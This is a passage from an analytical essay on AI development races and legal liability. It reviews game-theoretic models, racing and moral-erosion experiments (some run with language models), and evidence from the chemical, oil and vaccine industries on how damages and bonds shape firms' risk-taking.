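
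The models differ on how each company responds to a new competitor, because Gan assumes that the new company brings its own compute instead of taking a share of the existing supply. If the new company also adds its own danger, each company may devote less of its compute to capability research, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Audits and shared research

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, companies would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would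 fall from 75 to 54 percent, whereas it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace.

Negligence law could have the same problem if courts asked only whether a developer had done enough safety research. A developer that met the standard could then use the added safety to go faster. To prevent that, courts would have to judge the pace of development as well as the precautions.

In the model, complete sharing of research would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward. A company deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh the time saved for everyone against the danger to everyone, the same comparison used to set the common rule. The average share of compute used for capability research would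 fall to 0.06 percent.

Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, open releases come after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and companies keep some findings private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can use the published work too.

### When danger slows a race

Models of AI races differ on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make competitors more careful. Much of the difference comes from how much of the danger a firm is assumed to remove by holding back. In Tan's model, it removes none because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. In Gan's model, it removes its own third of the danger. Other economists assume that a firm can sometimes remove all of the danger, and find that high risk can stop a race.

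In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or accelerate. Both suffer the same harm if either accelerates, and no such harm if both are careful. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected winnings by 20.

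With a shared cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With a shared cost of 30, a country does worse by accelerating if its rival is careful, so mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate expects to bear the cost either way, so it gains 20 by accelerating too, however large the cost is. At this higher cost, the model therefore produces Tan's result when each country expects the other to accelerate, and restraint when each expects the other to be careful.

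The damages needed to deter a company depend in the same way on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the competitors are companies, the shared cost is 10, and a company that accelerates and wins has to pay damages. Damages of about 13 would be enough to deter it from accelerating against a careful rival, but they would have to be 40 if it were sure the rival would accelerate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far the more advanced firm is ahead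 of safety. If that risk is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Between 2.5 and 5 percent, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety. Above 5 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

High risk leads the leader to slow down here because all the danger comes from the leader. By slowing down, it makes both firms safe until the other catches up, and it can speed up again at any moment. High risk doesn't have this effect if safety has already fallen far behind, because the leader would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

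Fudenberg and Koh do not model lawsuits, but they note that restraint would be easier if firms bore some of society's losses. In the example, if the risk were 2 percent a year, damages worth about a quarter of a firm's value would be enough to make restraint possible, assuming the firm could still pay them. That is far less than 32 times its stake. In Gan's model, each firm sets its pace once, so damages have to outweigh the whole advantage of getting ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, which removes much of that advantage, so damages only have to make mutual restraint more attractive than mutual racing.

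Restraint of this kind depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Developers have unreleased models, and the longer these stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay before rivals learn of each other's progress is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

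*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they are slow to learn of a stop, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Distrust can be worse, because every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who agreed but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

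Liability might help developers trust each other more, because a developer that knows its rival also faces large damages has more reason to expect that rival to stop. It would not build that trust if the main rival has few assets or is beyond the reach of the courts.

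## Experiments: racing games and the excuse that someone else would do it

Models of AI races assume that competitors choose by weighing the prize against the danger. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by paying people to race each other in simple games. Behavioural economists have also tested whether people do more harm when they believe someone else would do it anyway. The racing games resemble liability more closely, because players risk only their own money. The other experiments concern conscience, which the presence of a rival may weaken even if the threat of damages stays the same.

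### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In every round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

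Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round, the players also share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and choosing Safe loses a player 1 point. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does.

A winner who has played Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser never suffers a setback, so the penalty works like private liability that falls on the winner alone, which restores deterrence in Tan's model. It also has a limit like bankruptcy, since players cannot lose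 more than they earned in the race.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent risk, so the player's expected score rises to 99. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, with an expected score of about 7 points each. The penalty therefore strongly discourages choosing Unsafe in every round but does little to discourage choosing it once to finish half a step ahead.

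### What a larger penalty did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but players did not. In the researchers' theoretical model, where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe play can fall from 98 to 2 percent between those two levels.

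The drop between 10 and 60 percent is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The drop is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allows for the influence that paired players have on each other.

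This is weak evidence that bigger penalties slow a race, and also weak evidence that rivalry makes penalties ineffective, because every player had a rival. To measure how much a rival weakens the deterrent, an experimenter would need to offer the same choices and penalties to people playing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the mechanisms that future versions of the game should test.

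### Behind and ahead

Players responded more clearly to each other than to the penalty. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences, using the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the association shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

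The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, also needs qualifying. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Being ahead did not make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

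The rules suggest an explanation other than fear of losing. A player who is far behind and expects to lose still earns the extra 1.4 points for every Unsafe choice, and faces no penalty without catching up. That player is like a judgment-proof firm, which can ignore damages it will never pay. But a real developer that comes second can still be sued if its system hurts someone.

### Language models in the same race

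In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game and compared their choices with those of the human players. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the rounded percentage of choices that were Unsafe, excluding the human players' first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
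| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the penalty grew, while the two OpenAI models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The same penalty can therefore deter one decision-maker almost completely and have little effect on another. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

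The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the penalty. When Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, the boldest description produced more Unsafe play than the most cautious one, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood what they stood to lose. In a separate test, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but got only 17 percent of the expected-payoff calculations right, and a player needs to work out the expected penalty to weigh it against the prize.

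Only the two small OpenAI models played the published races with three to five companies. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model shows the steady rise in danger that Armstrong and his co-authors predict as teams join a race, but this is a poor test of the prediction because adding companies also changed the points available in each round and the length of the prompt.

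Position mattered for GPT-5 nano but hardly at all for GPT-5.4 nano. In these larger races, without any description of the executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the executive was described as bolder, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe more often in the lead than at the back. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because Unsafe choices put players in the lead.

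### Mice, money and markets

The setbacks in these games hurt only the player. Most people are reluctant to hurt others even if they wouldn't have to pay for the harm, and competition might weaken that reluctance.

The best-known experiment on this question is a 2013 study by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. According to Legal Planet's *On Our Reading List* (2013), participants saw a video of a mouse being killed and learned that their choices would decide whether another mouse lived. Some chose alone between receiving €10 and saving the mouse. Others bargained with a buyer, and the mouse died if they agreed on a deal. A third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

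Among those deciding alone, 46.0 percent took the money, while 72.2 percent of sellers bargaining with a single buyer were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found almost the same gap with a different harm. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Among people who decided once outside a market, 41.2 percent were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 74.5 percent among people who bargained in a market ten times.

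But the original study compared one decision outside the market with ten inside it. When Bartling and colleagues held the number of decisions constant, the market made no significant difference. With one decision, the shares were 41.2 percent outside the market and 41.8 percent inside it, and with ten they were 69.4 and 74.5 percent. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the scoring, which used the lowest price each person accepted in any round and so gave people ten chances to accept a low one. Scoring people by their median price instead gives about 57 percent in both settings, which is still higher than for a single decision.

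This critique undermines the claim about markets but has little bearing on the excuse that someone else would do it. In the two-person bargains, either person could save the mouse or the donation by refusing to trade, because nobody was waiting to take their place.

### When one refusal changes nothing

Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people in groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone who agreed to the killing received €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. Of the people in groups, 58.6 percent agreed, compared with 46.0 percent of 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse. At least one person agreed in every group, so all the groups' mice died. The comparison group matches the one in the 2013 study in size and result, so the two studies probably share those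 participants and should not count as fully independent evidence.

Their explanation is that a person takes the money if its value exceeds *p* × *c*, where *c* is the moral cost of causing the harm and *p* is the chance that refusing would prevent it. Someone who would feel €30 worth of guilt refuses €10 when deciding alone. If they think there is only a 20 percent chance that everyone else will refuse, the expected guilt falls to €6, and they take the money.

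Expected liability doesn't depend on *p*. If the same person also expected to pay €5 in damages for agreeing, the total cost would be €11, and they would refuse again. A rival willing to do the harm reduces the guilt but leaves the damages at €5, unless the court accepts the excuse or divides the damages among everyone who agreed. Evidence that competition weakens conscience therefore doesn't show that it weakens liability. It may even be a reason to want liability, since a developer that no longer feels guilty would still want to avoid paying damages.

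Participants' beliefs about the others were closely linked to their own choices. Of the 17 who thought that nobody else in their group had agreed to the killing, only one agreed. Among those who saw no chance of making a difference, about 18 percent still refused the money. The choices may partly explain the beliefs, because participants stated their beliefs after choosing and may have been making excuses. Selfish people may also assume that others are selfish. Falk and Szech checked for self-serving answers in a later, similar experiment by asking 87 outsiders to predict the results. The outsiders' predictions were very similar to the participants' beliefs, which makes deliberate excuse-making less likely but doesn't rule out that participants assumed others were like themselves.

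The later experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Each participant could take €10 or let €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, if even one member took the money, the charity lost the whole €120. The money was taken by 39.7 percent of people deciding alone, 58.3 percent of those in groups that chose at the same time, and 72.1 percent of those in groups that chose one after another.

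Of these groups, the ones that chose in turn most resemble an industry in which companies can see what others have released. The first person to choose was about as generous as someone deciding alone, even though any of the seven others could still take the money. Once anyone had taken it, almost everyone after them did too. When participants played a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups choosing together and 14.2 in groups choosing in turn, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. In the journal version of the study, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) also report that the effect grows with experience.

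The participants were mainly undergraduates, and €10 is a small temptation compared with the prize in an AI race. Lawyers and concern for the company's reputation might make the excuse less persuasive to a board than it was to students, while a duty to shareholders could make it more persuasive.

### Markets with replacements waiting

The larger market in the 2013 mouse study had two more sellers than buyers, so another seller could replace a reluctant one. About 76 percent of participants were willing to trade a mouse's life for €10, only slightly more than in the two-person bargains. But each person could trade only once, which limited how much one willing trader could offset others' restraint.

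Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, removed that limit. They ran markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit per period in one version and three in another. In a third version, any single trader could buy or sell as many units as the whole market would trade, so a trader who held back could expect someone else to make the trade instead.

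Some trades brought a tiny profit but still cancelled a vaccine donation. In the single-unit market, 16 percent of participants attempted such trades, compared with 32 percent in the three-unit market and 83 percent when anyone could serve the whole market. Trading in that last version was statistically indistinguishable from what economists would predict if nobody cared about the vaccines.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few unscrupulous traders had produced this result by taking over the market. They ran the unlimited version with groups made up only of people whose moral preferences were close to the median, and trading was just as selfish. In further sessions, people traded more when they thought others would replace them. The researchers conclude that the main cause was the excuse that someone else would do it, rather than the influence of the worst traders.

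They also found some moral erosion in the single-unit market, even though people deciding outside a market repeated their choices as often as traders did. This conflicts with Bartling and colleagues' finding that repetition explains the whole gap. The two studies used different markets and comparison groups, so the disagreement over ordinary markets remains unresolved. That disagreement matters less for an AI race, where the question is what happens when a competitor is ready to take over.

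After trading in the multi-unit markets, participants thought the others were less moral than those people's private choices had shown. They seem to have taken selfish trading as a sign of selfish character and underestimated how much of it came from everyone using the same excuse. If executives make the same mistake about their rivals, they will underestimate the chance of mutual restraint.

### When a norm defeats the excuse

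Some experiments suggest that the excuse has limits. In their 2017 working paper *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. In the journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

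The vaccine markets suggest the opposite. Participants there rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three versions, yet they ignored their own judgement almost completely once others could replace them. Disapproval did not reliably restrain people in the leprosy experiment either. When Bartling and colleagues asked 62 people how most others would judge taking the money, 61 expected disapproval, but about four in ten of those deciding once were willing to take 10 francs or less. A norm may need to be very clear, or backed by some penalty, to restrain people who think a rival will act anyway.

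Developers may have no such norm, since many people regard building powerful AI as legitimate and even admirable. Court judgments against careless developers could help create one by publicly marking certain conduct as wrong, as well as making it expensive. None of these experiments includes a court, so they don't test that possibility.

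## Statistics from other hazardous industries: where dangerous work goes when liability rises

Economists have used records from factories, chemical plants and oil fields to test whether liability moves dangerous work to firms that cannot pay damages. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real companies that face lawsuits, choose how to organise themselves and sometimes go bankrupt. Economists find that firms with few assets take more risks, and that some owners seem to arrange their businesses to take advantage of this. It is harder to prove that liability moves work to such firms. In Texas, a rule requiring oil producers to guarantee their clean-up costs in advance shifted work in the opposite direction, from small firms to larger ones.

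### Small firms in dangerous trades

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American manufacturer, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two of its former employees. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe what followed in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

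In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for workers' illnesses was growing. Because some of these illnesses appear long after exposure to a toxic substance, a large company can try to avoid liability by passing the hazardous stage of production to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins found that more small firms entered industries where the potential liability was high, and concluded that companies were spinning off dangerous work to protect their assets.

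The main weakness is that a count of new firms doesn't show why they entered. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that higher liability can attract small firms even if every firm can pay damages in full. In Hamilton's model, part of the damage from an accident rises with the square of a firm's output. If a change in the law quadruples that part, the output at which a firm's average cost is lowest falls by half. Suppose the product originally sold for a fifth of the most that any buyer would pay. Its price would then rise by 41 percent and total sales would fall by 10 percent, but the number of firms would rise by 79 percent because each would produce half as much. No firm in this example is avoiding liability, and the new firms are as careful as they should be.

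Alberini and Austin had data on firms and also counted the people injured in chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995. They compared states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up hazardous sites with states that required proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability grew from 27 to 40 over the period.

Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability cut injuries by roughly half once they modelled states' decisions to adopt it. This adjustment mattered because states with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Without it, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, and still about 40 percent more after allowing for lasting differences between states.

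The source of the injuries also differed. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no detectable effect. In negligence states, a 1 percent increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries, and the number of small plants had no significant effect. Alberini and Austin interpret this as a sign that large firms had handed risky work to small ones. But the pattern would look much the same if strict liability had just made large firms more careful.

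Their measure of size is also crude, because a plant with 15 workers may belong to a wealthy corporation. They had no data on firms' assets or insurance, and their software could not calculate the proper margins of error. An earlier study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998), found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, but found no such pattern for a group of industrial solvents. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that "their number has not necessarily grown". The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about carelessness than for the claim that many new firms appeared.

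### Subsidiaries with shallow pockets

A large company can also keep the dangerous work but put it in a subsidiary. The law usually treats the subsidiary as a separate company, so the parent can lose only what it has invested there. In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about toxic waste sites. Some federal appeals courts had been making a parent company pay for a clean-up if it controlled the polluting subsidiary, or merely had the power to. After *Bestfoods*, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

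Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view. They studied 6,953 parent companies and compared plants that shared a parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production.

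The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the theory predicts, since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. The companies did not choose when or where the law would change, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of large and small firms. Another study, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, links each extra layer of corporate structure to a 39 percent increase in toxic emissions, but companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers.

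*Bestfoods* concerned plants that were already in subsidiaries, so the results don't show work moving anywhere. Parents that gained protection became somewhat less careful but did not abandon care, perhaps because they still had regulators to satisfy and a valuable subsidiary to lose. The incentive to neglect safety should be greater when the possible harm is larger. Akey and Appel put the average cost of a clean-up under the federal programme at $43 million, but the EPA has claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

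### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

An oil well that isn't plugged with cement or another seal at the end of its life can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If the owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the well is an "orphan" and the state has to pay to plug it. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond, which guarantees money for cleanup if the producer fails to do it. Insurers who sell these bonds charge according to the risk. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers looked at each driller's ability to pay and safety record.

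Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how firms responded to the bond requirement. It took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Because the state assigns the renewal months, Boomhower could compare firms that already had to post bonds with similar firms that did not yet have to. The table gives the percentage of firms producing before 1997 that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February.

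| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The rule raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, almost entirely among smaller firms. The smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year. The smallest 80 percent of firms also cut production by about 5 percent when they became bonded. The smallest 60 percent transferred 12.8 percent of their high-quality leases (rights to produce on a piece of land) to other operators that year, compared with 3.9 percent in the surrounding years. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

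The number of wells that firms leaving the industry orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The figures for blowouts and violations are less reliable than those for exit. Boomhower's online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* compares the years before and after the law passed, so anything else that changed in mid-2001 could have contributed. The blowout records cover the whole state and do not show which firms improved. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent, with a wide margin of error. Boomhower checked every other oil and gas rule that Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found most were procedural and unlikely to explain the change.

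Some of the firms that left may have been sound. According to a Texas House Research Organization summary of a 2003 bill, supporters wanted to protect small producers from the new rule because many could not find a bond at a reasonable price after the attacks of September 11, 2001 unsettled the insurance market. These statistics don't show whether a firm was unable to buy a bond because it was dangerous or because insurers were nervous.

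### Selling old wells to small companies

A bond changes behaviour only if it is large enough. Suppose plugging a well costs $50,000 and its owner has posted a $10,000 bond. An owner with no other assets at stake saves $40,000 by walking away. A large oil company can't walk away as easily because the state could pursue its other assets, so the well is worth more to a small company than to a large one.

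In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) tested whether wells move accordingly, using hundreds of thousands of sales in California, Texas, Pennsylvania and Colorado between 1992 and 2023. Armitage says in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans with Sarah Armitage* that about 8 percent of wells are sold in a typical year, excluding large mergers and internal reorganisations. Wells are more likely to be sold as their expected revenue falls. The most valuable quarter tend to go to buyers larger than the seller, and the rest to smaller buyers.

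Industry groups' explanation is that small companies are better at running old wells cheaply. Armitage and colleagues find that sold wells later produce about as much as similar unsold wells. But wells sold after the age of 15 were less likely to have been plugged five to ten years later, even among wells that had stopped producing. That fits liability avoidance better than skilful management. The comparison allows for each well's age, depth, past production and likely plugging cost, though sellers may know about problems that the data don't record.

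Owners can also put off the expense without selling. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports claims that companies keep wells running at the bare minimum to avoid ever plugging them. The bonds are often too small to discourage these practices. Texas holds $565 million in bonds against a projected clean-up bill of $37.9 billion, according to High Country News. On federal land, the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 a well, while reclaiming a well cost about $71,000.

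Bond requirements are also easy for a later government to weaken. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) describes a proposal to return the recently raised federal minimums to their levels from the 1950s and 1960s. By contrast, Utah and New Mexico now require companies to set aside enough money to plug their wells, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (Peltz, 2026).

### When makers leave the market

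Liability can also drive out firms that are able to pay. The best-known case is the American market for the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted that parents filed nine lawsuits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that moved most claims to a public compensation fund.

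Many of the parents believed that the vaccine had caused brain damage, but later research cast serious doubt on that link. The episode shows that fear of damages can drive companies out of a market even when their product is much safer than plaintiffs claim. It is weaker evidence about the AI race, because the vaccine makers were giving up a small, low-profit business. A company that expects AI to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars would need to fear much larger judgments before it left.

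Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, manufacturers with higher liability costs did more product research, presumably to find safer designs. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, and the effect turned negative only at very high levels. The comparison is limited because industries with high liability costs also differ in other ways, and some may do more research for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

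Liability could also either discourage or encourage innovation in medical devices. Doctors who fear lawsuits may avoid unfamiliar technology, or they may adopt new devices that make treatment safer, as the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo explain in a research brief for the Cato Institute. Their paper *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, with the largest fall in the fields of medicine where patients sue most often. Liability had apparently been encouraging inventors by giving doctors a reason to buy safer equipment. Patents are an imperfect measure, since many never lead to a product.

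Their later study of medical implants found the opposite effect. Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in them. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but its legal costs far exceeded what it earned from selling the plastic for implants, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. These companies had no easy substitute for the material, while the suppliers had other customers. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, while patenting of the plastics did not change significantly.

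A frontier developer that sells access to its model could be in DuPont's position. If a small medical software company used the model, harmed patients and went bankrupt, the patients' lawyers would turn to the developer. The developer might respond by making its model safer, but it could also refuse to serve medical customers or require them to carry insurance. DuPont's plastic was a minor product that it could stop selling to one industry at little cost, and developers could likewise drop their riskiest customers while staying in the AI race.

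### Who could follow a frontier developer

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a firm with few assets can hardly lead the race. A developer also can't easily hand the work to a small contractor, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone, because the chips, the researchers and the trained model make up most of the company's value. It could put them in a subsidiary, but a court could then seize the subsidiary's substantial assets. A parent that trained or tested the model itself would probably also be liable for its own carelessness, much as a parent that runs a polluting plant is under *Bestfoods*.

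In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The estimate covers the cost of getting results from a model, not the cost of training one, so it doesn't mean that a small firm could soon build its own copy of today's best system. But a small firm can offer a dangerous service using a model that somebody else trained. Liability is therefore likely to have more influence on who first develops a dangerous capability than on who is using it two years later.

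The spill and oil statistics suggest that these small firms would be less careful than large ones, and the Texas results suggest that compulsory bonds or insurance would help. In the earlier example, the firm with $5 billion in assets would not spend $500 million on testing to cut its risk of an accident by three percentage points. If the law required $20 billion of insurance, at a premium that matched the risk, testing would cut the premium by $600 million, so the firm would do it. With $10 billion of cover, roughly the most that Weil thinks insurers usually offer, testing would cut the premium by $300 million. It would also protect $150 million of the firm's own money, but the total saving of $450 million would still be less than the cost of testing.

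Insurance does less to address the race between developers. A bond makes a poor firm behave like a rich one, but even a rich firm may skip the test if the prize is large enough.

Insurers would also find AI harder to price than oil wells. In Texas they could look at a driller's past violations and the known cost of plugging a well, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to work from. Trout warns that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, or settle for box-checking that does little for safety. Trout proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the major developers to set up a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the money at risk would still be its own.

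A bond requirement might slow a race indirectly by reducing the number of competitors, which lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. In Texas, though, the firms that left were mostly the smallest, and the largest fifth carried on as before. If the same happened in AI, bonds would remove trailing companies while the leaders kept racing each other.

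## Court decisions: defendants who say the harm would have happened anyway

The leading AI developers have enough money to be worth suing, so whether the threat of damages deters them depends a good deal on how courts would treat the argument that a rival would have done the same harm. Judges have heard similar arguments from railways, carmakers, tobacco companies and doctors for more than a century. Their rulings depend mostly on whether the other cause was already operating when the harm occurred, and on whether that cause was anyone's fault.

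### What the but-for test compares

Under the but-for test, a defendant's wrongful conduct counts as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the ordinary rule in section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. According to the draft commentary, a defendant who meets this test is not excused because the harm also had other causes, innocent or wrongful. A developer therefore has to argue that the harm would have happened without its own contribution, and showing that a criminal or a customer also contributed is not enough.

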